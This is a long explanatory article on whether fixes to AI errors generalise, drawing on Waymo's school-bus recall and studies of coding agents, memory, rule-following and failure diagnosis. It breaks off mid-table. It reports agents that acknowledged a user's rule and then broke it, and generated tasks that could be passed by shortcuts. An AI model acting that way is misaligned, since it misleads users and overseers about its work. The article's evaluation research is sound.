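# Testing whether a fix to an AI error also holds for other cases with the same cause

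## What it means for a fix to generalise

A correction to an AI system generalises if it also prevents the error in other cases with the same cause, including cases that look quite different from the first. The correction might be a user telling an assistant that a total is wrong, or a company patching the software of its driverless cars. A correction can remove one mistake without removing its cause, and the mistake then returns elsewhere. To test whether a correction generalises, someone has to work out why the error occurred, collect or build other cases in which the same thing could go wrong, and count how often it does.

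### School buses in Austin

In one well-documented case, Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, kept driving past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus that is showing its stop signals, and to remain stopped. By 20 November 2025, the Austin Independent School District had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, according to its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025).

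Waymo had by then found a cause, which it described in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The driving software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved off to clear the path while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

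Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction without waiting for the next regular update, and between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected cars. The new software no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo said it believed the changes had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

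Austin ISD complained that five of its 19 violations involving Waymo cars came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix. The district's videos cover 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so the five happened during the rollout, when some of the cars may still have been running the old software.

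Later incidents are harder to explain away. On 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's account in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. In late January 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) put the Austin total at 23. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put it at two dozen or more, with at least four since the update. A district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket.

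In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It did so because most of the incidents in its investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo had reported the remedy complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

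The update may still have done what Waymo built it to do, because one of the later incidents seems to have had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus, and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency has yet to determine a probable cause. If the account is correct, correcting how the software treats priority vehicles could not have prevented the incident, because the car had stopped properly and then acted on a person's wrong answer.

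Several causes seem to have been at work before the update too. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour it had found, but Austin alone recorded 19 violations over roughly the same months, so at least seven of Austin's cases were not among Waymo's 12. The district's transportation director told School Transportation News that some of the cars had not stopped before approaching the bus, which is not quite the fault in the recall filing. The incident that first prompted the federal investigation also looked different. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. Cars can evidently pass a stopped school bus for more than one reason, and a fix for one cause can hold while the others continue. NHTSA's query is meant to identify the causes of the later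 incidents, and until it does, nobody outside Waymo can say with confidence whether the original fault came back.

### A fire truck and a school bus

*Position* (2026), by Chang, Shen and colleagues, most of them researchers at the chip maker Nvidia, begins with the reverse problem, in which two failures look different but supposedly have the same cause. In February 2023 a Tesla ran into a fire truck that was attending another incident on a Californian motorway. The crash killed the Tesla's driver and injured four firefighters, and the company later told regulators that its driver-assistance system had been on, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Tesla that hit fire truck in deadly I-680 crash in Walnut Creek* (2023). The second event, in 2025, involved a Tesla and a parked school bus with its lights on. Chang and colleagues consider the two functionally identical because, on their reading, the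 system failed both times to stop for a public service vehicle standing in traffic with pedestrians nearby. They argue that Tesla had fixed only the fire-truck case, and that a fix aimed at the whole group of such cases would have prevented the later failure. They also support this argument with a mathematical model of repeated fixes.

The example illustrates the idea clearly but is rather poor evidence for it. The paper infers that Tesla had patched the fire-truck case because there were no further reports of such crashes. It also infers the common cause, since it cites no investigation that traced both events to the same fault. The second event was a staged test by the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's software, and the paper's source for it is Dnistran (2025), *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies*. In all eight runs, the car drove past a stopped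 school bus and hit a child-sized dummy, then braked to a halt. The car was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), while the 2023 crash happened on Autopilot, an older and simpler Tesla system, so it is doubtful whether the two events involved the same software.

### An example with euros and dollars

Outsiders seldom learn the cause of a road incident, so an invented example is easier to use for a definition. A user asks an AI assistant to total the expenses of a trip, which were 40 euros for dinner and 60 dollars for a taxi. The assistant answers 100 dollars. The user points out that the euros need converting first; at an exchange rate of 1.10 dollars to the euro, the total is 104 dollars. The assistant apologises and gives the right figure.

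For testing purposes, the *cause* of an error is the condition and the wrong or missing step that together produce it, described specifically enough that someone can check a new case for them. Here the condition is that the amounts to be added are in different units, and the missing step is converting them to a common unit. "The assistant is careless with money" is too vague to state the cause, because nobody could tell from it which new cases are at risk. A *fix* is any change meant to stop the error, such as a note in the assistant's memory, a written rule in its instructions, an automatic check that inspects sums before the user sees them, or further training that changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output.

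Four kinds of later case show how far a fix reaches.

| Kind of case | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat: the same error on the same task or input | The same dinner and taxi | Convert, and answer 104 dollars |
| Near variant: the same cause in much the same setting | Pounds and dollars in a travel budget | Convert to one currency, then add |
| Far variant: the same cause in a different setting | 3 hours and 45 minutes in a timesheet | Convert, and answer 3.75 hours, not 48 |
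| Near miss: a similar-looking case to which the correction does not apply | 12 notebooks at 4 dollars each | Multiply as usual, and answer 48 dollars |

A note that reads "always convert euros to dollars" would not help with the timesheet, which has no currencies, receipts or exchange rates in it. The notebooks are in the table to test whether a fix is too broad. A price and a quantity have different units, but multiplying them is correct. An assistant that had learned "never combine different units" would avoid the original error but wrongly object to an ordinary invoice.

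The assistant needs an *invariant*, a statement that must hold in every case within its *scope*, whatever the wording or setting. For example, the invariant "Amounts in a sum share one unit" applies to addition and, if slightly reworded, to subtraction and comparison, but not to multiplication.

Much of this comes from software engineering. Programmers who fix a bug commonly keep a test that reproduces it, called a regression test, and rerun it after every later change to check that the bug hasn't returned. Careful teams also look for sibling bugs, where the same mistake appears elsewhere in the code, because someone who misunderstood a function once has probably misused it in other places. In 2020 two groups brought related methods to language models. CheckList, by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, gave testers templates for producing many short inputs that probe a single ability. Some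 of its tests changed a detail such as a person's name and required the output to stay the same. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to existing test questions, usually so that the right answer changes. CheckList's tests resemble near variants, and contrast sets resemble near misses. However, both methods were designed to test models as they stood, not to measure the effect of a particular correction.

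### Measuring the effect of a fix

After a fix, the tester can rerun the original case. If the assistant still answers 100 dollars, the fix has not worked. An answer of 104 is much weaker evidence that it has, because a note that reads "the dinner and the taxi come to 104 dollars" would also produce that answer and do nothing for the travel budget. The answer could also be right by chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the assistant fails to convert in 40% of its attempts. Then, with no fix at all, a single rerun comes out right 60% of the time, and three independent reruns all come out right about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

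A better test uses new cases and runs them twice, without the fix and with it. The *baseline incidence* is how often the error occurs on these later cases when nobody has made a fix. The *recurrence rate* is how often it occurs on them after the fix. The difference is the *retention gain*:

retention gain = baseline incidence − recurrence rate

Suppose a tester prepares 20 near variants and 20 far variants. Without a fix, the assistant mixes units in 8 of each, so the baseline incidence is 16 out of 40, or 40%. The tester then adds a note about converting currencies and runs all 40 again. The assistant now errs on 1 near variant and 7 far ones, so the recurrence rate is 8 out of 40, or 20%, and the retention gain is 20 percentage points. The gain is 35 points for the near variants (from 40% to 5%) but only 5 for the far variants (from 40% to 35%). That 5-point gain is a difference of one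 case and could easily be luck. The note has taught the assistant something about currencies, but there is no clear evidence that it has taught it anything about units in general.

The recurrence rate of 20% doesn't show whether the note worked unless the tester also reports the baseline. If the baseline were also 20%, the note would have achieved nothing, and if it were 10%, the note would have made matters worse. A very low recurrence rate needs the same comparison, since the new cases may have been so easy that the assistant would have got them right without the note. Even when the retention gain is large, the tester still needs to try near misses, because an assistant that refused to add anything would also stop mixing units.

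For Waymo, the public figures allow only a rough estimate of this kind. Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the update. It recorded at least four in the nearly ten weeks from the end of the rollout to late January, a period that included the winter holidays, or about 0.4 a week. That fits Waymo's statement in January that its performance had materially improved. NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the remedy is also compatible with an improvement, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the remedy was complete, and the regulator opened its query almost a year later.

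But the weekly count doesn't give a rate per encounter, and the number of Waymo cars near school buses may have changed over these months. A true baseline would require running the old software on the same later encounters as the new, which is possible in simulation but not on the street. The company's claim to do better than human drivers also lacks a rate per encounter. People in Austin illegally pass a little over 7,000 school buses a year, according to School Transportation News, but they presumably also encounter far more of them than Waymo's cars do. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, but doesn't give a figure for Austin. In December 2025, NHTSA asked the company how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.

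## Why a corrected model makes the same mistake again

Suppose that a week after the user corrected its currencies, the assistant from the expenses example adds 3 hours to 45 minutes without converting the units. It may have kept no record of the correction, or only a note that mentions euros and dollars. Its instructions may have included a well-worded rule about units that it didn't apply. Or it may never have had a general way of checking units, and reached its corrected answer of 104 dollars by a narrower method, such as converting whenever the word "euros" appears. The user sees the same kind of wrong total in each case, but a fix for one of these problems may not fix another.

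### Corrections the agent does not keep

When a user corrects a language model in conversation, the model's weights do not change. The correction is only added to the context, the text the model reads before writing its next reply. A new conversation starts without that text unless the assistant has saved some of it to a file or memory store that later conversations load.

In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a correction survives this in coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read files, write code and run tests with little supervision. They ran three agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, on the same open model, Qwen3.6. The errors were security vulnerabilities in code that otherwise met the task's requirements. Each vulnerability belonged to a type in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

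The experiment used 14 sequences of tasks, which the researchers call chains. Each chain began with a Python task on which all three agents had written working but insecure code. The agent saw which security tests its code had failed, including the inputs and expected results, but nobody named the weakness or suggested a repair. If its repaired code passed both the functional and security tests, the agent worked on zero, three or six tasks with other weaknesses, and then on two new tasks with the original type of weakness. One was a variant of the repaired task, from the same "task family" in the benchmark, and the other came from a different family. These correspond roughly to near and far variants.

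The agents met the later tasks under four conditions:

- in the baseline, the agent had never seen the earlier failure;
- in a new session, it started a fresh conversation and had only what it had chosen to save in its instruction files or memory;
- in the same session, the conversation continued, so the failed code and the repair were still in the context;
- with its own note, the agent started a fresh conversation after the researchers had asked it to write what it had learned in a file that it reads before every task.

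The researchers ran each later task five times per condition. They counted a recurrence when the code passed its functional tests but failed its security tests, and compared the recurrence rate with the baseline incidence.

The three agents, each tested on 14 chains, repaired 36 of the 42 vulnerabilities (85.7%). In a new session, they introduced the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% in the baseline. The retention gain was 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. The gain was 5.2 points for Codex and 1.9 for Claude Code, while Qwen Code did 3.8 points worse than its baseline.

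All the agents had their memory features switched on, but none of them recorded the repair, and Guo and colleagues found no trace of it in any of the 36 later sessions. An agent in a new session was therefore in practically the same position as one that had never seen the failure, which is why the two rates are almost equal. The result shows that these agents don't save such lessons unprompted, but it didn't test how well they would use a saved one.

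It also gives a rough idea of the noise in the experiment. Across two kinds of later task and three distances from the repair, the new-session gains ranged from −3.3 to +6.1 points, although the agents had kept nothing that could cause a gain. The largest gain passed the paper's test for a real effect, even though it came after six intervening tasks, where a lingering effect of the repair would be least likely.

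### Corrections tied to the old case

In the other two conditions, the agent does have the correction. The table gives the recurrence rates that Guo and colleagues found immediately after the repair and six tasks later.

| Condition | Same family, immediately | Same family, six tasks later | Other family, immediately | Other family, six tasks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier fix (baseline) | 36.7% | 36.7% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
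| New session | 35.6% | 30.6% | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Same session | 13.9% | 15.4% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Own note | 13.9% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 16.7% |

With the repair still in the context, recurrence on a variant of the repaired task fell from 36.7% to 13.9%, and it was still low six tasks later. The same agents could write the secure version when they had the repair to consult, so a lack of skill can't explain their failures in new sessions. On a task from another family, the repair made no measurable difference. There, 36 of 180 runs were insecure (20.0%), compared with 33 (18.3%) at baseline. This is like the assistant converting pounds correctly in a travel budget, then getting the timesheet wrong later in the same conversation.

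The agents' own notes showed a similar pattern. When asked for a note, the agents wrote one in 28 of 36 cases, and on the same family the notes worked as well as keeping the whole conversation. Of the 28 notes, 13 tied the lesson to the functions or fields of the repaired task. On the other family, the notes reduced recurrence by 1.7 to 4.4 points. These reductions were too small to distinguish from zero, but they appeared at all three distances and may be real.

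Guo and colleagues conclude that what the agents retain is specific to the repaired task and doesn't extend to the type of weakness. One possible reason is that the context contains working code, which an agent can adapt to a similar task. For a task that looks different, the agent would first have to work out what type of weakness the repair fixed.

An earlier study in the same paper makes this conclusion less certain. It used 135 repairs and measured how often agents wrote code that was both working and secure on the next task. With the repair still in context, the rate on another family also rose, from 52.6% to 67.4% for Codex and from 54.3% to 70.9% for Claude Code, but stayed at 60.0% for Qwen Code. When the researchers instead pasted the failed code and its repair into a new session, the rate on another family rose by 9 to 10 points for Codex and Claude Code but fell to 50.9% for Qwen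 Code. The gains are large enough to suggest that some lessons carry over between families.

Differences in tasks and measures could explain why the two studies disagree. The earlier study's measure rises if an agent writes more code that works, even if the agent is no better at security. The recurrence rate counts only insecure code that works, so a run that produces broken code counts as a run without the error.

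The main experiment is also small. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling only 14 chains, so a modest gain is hard to detect. Recurrence on the other-family tasks started low, which left less room for improvement. If the repair had reduced recurrence there by the same proportion as in the same family, the rate would have fallen to about 7%. The results count against an effect that large, but the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of a few percentage points.

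The three agents share one model and differ only in the software around it, so they are not independent replications. The experiment can't show whether a stronger model would recognise the same weakness in an unfamiliar task. Every task was to write a single Python function, and the tasks covered 12 of the benchmark's 17 weakness types. The starting tasks were the ones the agents failed most often, so the overall rates are weak evidence about ordinary programming.

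The other-family tasks may also not share a cause, even if they share a CWE label. The label describes the kind of flaw in the finished code, not the step the agent left out. For example, two programs can both fail to limit how much a user may store, yet need different checks in different places. If the missing step differs between two tasks, there is no particular reason to expect a correction for the first to help with the second, so failure on the second isn't evidence that the lesson was narrow.

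This problem is more serious in *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which reports that 81% of an agent's failures were related to a later one. The agent worked through 500 tasks from Formula, a financial-reasoning benchmark, and added lessons to a written "playbook" as it went. It failed 142 tasks. For each failure, the researchers converted a description of the error and a diagnosis of its cause into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. They counted two failures as related if the similarity of their embeddings exceeded 0.8. By this standard, 115 failures had at least one related failure later in the run, and 73 had at least five.

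The figure measures how similar the descriptions are, which doesn't establish that the failures share a cause. All the tasks come from one benchmark about financial formulas, so the descriptions would probably share many words whatever had gone wrong. An early failure could also match any of more than a hundred later ones. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often two failures with known, different causes would pass the threshold. The method could also miss a shared cause, because descriptions such as "added euros to dollars" and "treated 45 minutes as 45 hours" have few words in common even though the missing step is the same.

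### Corrections the agent has but does not follow

A lesson may not change what an agent does, even if it has the right scope and is already in the agent's context. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this the access–compliance gap in *TellOnce*. They tested for it using corrections that one user gave to coding agents over about two months of daily work. In the 32 transcripts, they found 142 cases where they could match a correction to the behaviour that prompted it. In one case, paraphrased in the paper, the user complains that the agent has left debug files behind again and tells it to clean up before stopping.

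The researchers used these cases to build 19 coding tasks with 29 checks on cleanup, ways of working and style. They chose preferences that had come up repeatedly, removed them from the task descriptions, and built the stores of rules and memories from the other 123 cases. Six models then attempted the tasks under five conditions.

| What the agent had | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
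| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a stated scope and explicit checks | 70.1% |

The agents violated 68.4% of the preferences without any rules and 45.0% with the full list. The rules reduced violations by 23.4 points, but the agents still violated nearly half of the preferences. Mem0 did worse, but it supplied at most five memories per task, so some violations may have occurred because the relevant memory was missing, not because the agent failed to apply it.

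Removing the irrelevant rules from the list of 29 made no difference, which suggests that the agents had not lost track of the important ones. The results, 54.0% and 55.0%, differed by less than the weight of a single check. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that acknowledged the correction, or even repeated the rule in their plan, and then delivered work that broke it. Other agents recognised the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task.

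The best condition put the rules in a more precise form and checked the agent's behaviour against them while the agent worked. This diagnostic can't show how much of the improvement came from each change. All the corrections came from one person, so the percentages depend on what that person cared about. The researchers chose a single user to avoid mixing different people's preferences, and they don't present the figures as typical.

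Their later experiments show that the gap persists in newer models and varies widely with the task. Simulated users corrected the agents during a learning phase, and the agents then received the relevant learned rules as plain text. On the ClawArena benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna still violated at least one preference in 49.8% of rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol in 55.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 84.7%. On a set of travel-planning tasks, the rates were only 14% to 17%. Some violations may come from rules the system had learned badly rather than from failures to follow a clear rule.

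Long tasks probably make the problem worse, since the agent reads the rule at the start and does most of its work much later. Guo and colleagues saw signs of this when they moved from single functions to features in existing software projects, where an agent typically used its tools 108 times per task instead of 9. They examined 30 of these tasks that had ended in working but insecure code. In 10, Codex never opened the security guidance it was given, and in 16 others it read the guidance but didn't return to it after its first edit.

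Accumulating lessons can also make an agent less accurate. On a second financial benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues followed an agent that could add entries to its playbook but never revise or remove them. Its accuracy on separate validation tasks peaked at 57% after 150 training steps. By step 1,000, the playbook had grown to 919 entries and accuracy had fallen below 7%. Most of the final answers either contained no identifiable result or lacked the required number of labels. The researchers suspect that irrelevant and competing rules had made the instructions harder to follow. The playbook's length, about 147,000 tokens (word fragments), could also be responsible, since it grew as these rules accumulated.

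Keeping a record of a failed tool call in a small model's context can make the model more likely to repeat that call exactly. When an agent's tool call fails, its software usually adds the call and the error message to the context, then prompts the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested the effect of this on six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, all tiny by current standards. The main setting was a simulated office with twelve tools for things like calendars and contacts. Gumaan made each failing call by altering a correct one, such as by leaving out an argument, so that every model faced the same errors.

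The measure, which Gumaan calls the corrective gain, compares the probability that the model writes the failed call before and after the failure enters its context:

corrective gain = log P(failed call, before) − log P(failed call, after)

The gain was negative for all six models, meaning that the failed call became more probable after the error message. If the models had learned from the message, the call would have become less probable. The gain averaged −1.03 per token of the call, in natural logarithms, so the odds of each token rose by a factor of about 2.8. Among four candidate calls, the failed one's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

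To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no hint of success or failure. The total increase in log-probability then splits into two parts:

increase = effect of the call's presence + effect of the error message

For the smallest model, the increase was 23.9, of which 21.7 came from the presence of the call and 2.2 from the message. Across all the tests, the call's presence accounted for 83% of the effect. The models were mostly copying text in their context, and the information that the call had failed did little to stop them. An explicit instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help either. Deleting the failed attempt led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats, because it returned the model to the situation where it had made the error. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed about three quarters of the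 effect.

How often a model repeats a failed call varies widely between models. If each model always chose its most probable next token, it would reproduce the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. But the three SmolLM2 models would do so in 27% to 43% of cases, and the other three in at most 3%. Within a family, the effect was also weaker in larger models. In a straight-line projection, the effect disappears at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that estimate to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, so Gumaan rejects the projection.

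In the security experiment, by contrast, a record of the failure helped. But the context there also contained a repair that had passed its tests, so an agent that copied from its context had something correct to copy. The model was also much larger. Together, the two results suggest that a correction should include the right answer rather than only an error message.

### When there is no general procedure to correct

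A corrected model may repeat a mistake because it has no general procedure to be reminded of, such as checking the units before adding. It can reach correct answers by recognising a familiar kind of problem and reproducing its usual solution, so a correction may only add one more problem to those it recognises. The model's apology doesn't show whether it has the procedure, since it can write "I'll always check the units first" either way.

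Researchers have looked for this by changing problems that models can solve so that the usual solution no longer works. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues changed 279 difficult competition problems in this way. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the changed problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), Kai Yan and colleagues changed a single phrase in elementary-school problems and reported that the performance of leading models of the time, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, could fall by 60%. The changed problems work like near misses, and a model that fails them has applied a solution without checking whether its conditions hold.

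These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and the drops may not be as large today. Current models solve much harder mathematical problems but may still have the same habit. Measuring how much of it remains would require rerunning the tests with matched original and altered problems.

The closest evidence for a 2026 model again comes from the security experiment. Agents running on Qwen3.6 were no less likely to introduce the same type of weakness in a task from another family when a successful repair was still in the conversation. We would expect this if the model had learned only that solution, but it may also have learned a general procedure that the new task didn't trigger.

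Two further results from Guo and colleagues suggest that the model lacked a habit, not an ability. The mistake recurred less often when they restated a published security principle for the particular class of code. On ten tasks that required a limit on stored data, Codex without help wrote working code in 81% of runs, but none of it was secure. Once its written guidance included the missing check, it wrote code that was both working and secure in 68% of runs, so it could carry out the step when given explicit instructions. If a model can't do that, a better-worded note won't help, and the remaining options are adding an external check or changing the weights, which has limits of its own.

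### Recovering from a second error of the same type

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *When to Intervene?*. In 1,259 records of agents working on websites and in desktop applications, they identified 1,403 errors, of which the agents corrected 725 without outside help. They also found 613 pairs of errors in which an agent recovered from the first and later made the second in the same run. The agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, 76.0% of those that were of the same type as the earlier error (such as typing into the wrong field twice), and 47.5% of those that were of a different type.

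Duan and colleagues take this as a sign that recovering from an error helps an agent handle a similar one. That is plausible, and it fits the finding that a repair still in the context helps with variants of the same task. But the comparison is seriously flawed because every pair begins with an error from which the agent recovered, which tends to select types that are easy to recover from. If agents nearly always notice that they have typed into the wrong field, they will usually recover the second time whether or not they learned anything from the first. A fairer comparison would include second errors of the same type where the agent had not recovered from the first, or first errors of that type in similar runs.

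The counting method adds to the uncertainty because the researchers paired each recovered error with every later error in the run, so a single run with ten recovered errors of one type would contribute 45 pairs. A few such runs could account for much of the difference. The second recovery took no more steps than the first in 79.4% of same-type pairs, compared with 52.5% of different-type pairs, so the agents also seemed to recover faster when a type of error recurred. But these figures include ties, which are likely to be common when a typical recovery takes only two or three steps.

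More importantly, the study measures how agents deal with a second error, not whether they avoid one. In each of the 200 same-type pairs, an agent corrected an error and then made another of the same type in the same run. How often correcting an error prevented another is unknown, because the pairs include only runs in which a second error occurred.

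## Finding the cause and testing the explanation

Suppose a user gives an assistant receipts marked €40 and $60, and it reports a total of $100. The user can tell that the total is wrong but not why. The assistant may have overlooked the currency signs. It may have read them but added the numbers anyway because it has no habit of converting first. Or it may have recognized that it should convert, had no exchange rate, and added the figures without mentioning the problem.

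They predict different results on new cases, however.

| New case | If it overlooked the signs | If it has no conversion step | If it had no exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same receipts with "euros" and "dollars" written out | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The original receipts, with the exchange rate supplied | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 3 hours plus 45 minutes | Right | Wrong | Right |

No two columns are the same, so a tester who runs each case several times can tell the explanations apart. But supplying the exchange rate may remind the assistant to convert, in which case a right answer wouldn't show that it had only lacked the rate. A reference file with rates for a dozen currencies would be less of a hint. The assistant may also have more than one of these problems, which would produce a mixture of the patterns.

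### Reading the record of a failed run

Diagnosing a failed agent run usually means reading its log, which can contain dozens of steps, and identifying the step that caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models do this. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

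The labels may account for some of these misses. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and judged the labels uncertain in 14. Some runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In one run, a supervising agent told a browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

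Experts working independently disagree widely about which steps caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts went through 289 runs and flagged every step they thought helped to cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone flagged, 16.2% were flagged by all three experts and 56.1% by only one. The paper argues that a failure often has several reasonable explanations, and that models diagnose failures fairly well if the scoring allows for this. On the longer runs, the best model's ranking of suspect steps scored 0.44 for how closely it matched the experts' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and a random ranking scored 0.13. But the experts could flag as many steps as they liked, so some of their disagreement may concern minor errors. A model's agreement with the experts also doesn't show that their explanation is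 right.

More recent models have the same difficulty. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to identify the root-cause step in each of 1,496 failed runs. All three models agreed on 766 runs (51%), while 384 (26%) went to manual review because there was no majority.

"The step that caused the failure" can mean several things. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one where the agent decided on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the earliest step where a run went off course from the step that would have saved the run if corrected. If the assistant copies the amounts into a list without their currencies and adds them up ten steps later, one reader could reasonably blame the copying and another the addition.

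### Changing one step and rerunning

A person reading a log can find a possible explanation, but has to change something to test it. Ma and colleagues edit the plan or instruction at the suspected step, keep everything before it, and let the agents continue from there three times. They count the explanation as validated if at least two continuations succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the edit but make little progress. One refuted explanation was that a browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The researchers edited the step to direct the agent to open the file, but it had already done so, and the run failed again.

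Across three sets of general assistant tasks, this method validated 15% to 35% of the explanations and refuted 14% to 24%. Most of the remaining results were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't do what the edit required.

An agent can also succeed on a second try without any edit, so success after an edit could wrongly seem to confirm the explanation. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. In a simulated back office of an online shop, a model reads a failed run and chooses one step and a replacement action. The researchers restore the shop to its state before that step, make the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. For the placebo, they do the same with the agent's original action.

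Replaying the original action at a randomly chosen step, as a placebo, still led to success in 27.7% of continuations. Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, chose replacement actions that led to success in 55.8% of continuations. That was 51.3 points more than the placebo at the same steps, which means that few of its successful repairs were due to luck.

Canale and Soulis stress that a repair can beat the placebo without identifying the cause. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy could save the run, but so could entering the right amount at step 40. In the expenses example, someone could change the total to 104 dollars without learning why the assistant wrote 100. The choice of step is also unstable. Two models chose the same step 62% of the time, and GPT-6 Luna, when asked twice, chose the same step 74% of the time.

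### Testing an explanation on new tasks

Rerunning the old task can't show whether the same error will occur elsewhere. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, built an automated system that uses an explanation to construct new tasks and then runs the same agent on them. A language model first writes an explanation in four parts. For the expenses example, they might be:

- *wrong or missing step:* the assistant adds the amounts without converting them;
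- *place:* this happens when it calculates the total;
- *trigger:* the amounts are in different units;
- *correction:* convert the amounts to one unit before adding.

The step and the trigger together make up the cause of the error. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change the subject, data, tools, names or output format. In one of the paper's examples, an agent analyses a spreadsheet-style file and stops without saving the required report. In a sibling task, the agent queries a database instead but must still save the result.

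The wording of the trigger limits what the siblings can test. If the explanation gives the trigger as "euros and dollars", every sibling will involve currency and none will be a timesheet. Even if the error recurs in every sibling, the test won't show whether it also occurs with things other than currency.

A generated task may itself be faulty, so ProbeAgent applies three checks before using it:

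- It runs a reference solution, which must pass, and an agent that does nothing, which must fail.
- It inspects the checker, the program that marks the result, for hidden tests or tests that depend on outside resources.
- A separate model session, which can read the task but not change it, looks for shortcuts, missing instructions and leaked answers.

Over 1,451 rounds of task-building, the trial runs rejected 349 candidates, and the reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed them. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that made it possible to pass without doing the intended work. The trial runs can't detect this because neither the reference solution nor the idle agent uses such shortcuts. They can also miss a task that no longer resembles the original. The builder once turned a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines into an unrelated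 code-editing task. That task could have passed the trial runs if its solution and checker matched it.

Some faulty tasks still get through. In a manual audit of 20 environments, Huang and colleagues found six with a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. With so small a sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 52%. An agent that "fails" such a task may have done nothing wrong, and the explanation would describe an error that never happened. In a separate classification of 940 failures, only 5% were attributed to formatting or the software around the agent, so most of these flaws may have been harmless.

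Once a sibling passes the checks, the agent attempts it, and a judge model decides whether the explained error recurred. A task with a recurrence counts once, even if the error recurs in several attempts. The table gives the rule for each verdict and the results for the 119 explanations that reached this stage.

| Verdict | Sibling tasks tested | Tasks in which the error recurred | Explanations |
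|---|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | At least three | Two thirds or more | 20 (16.8%) |
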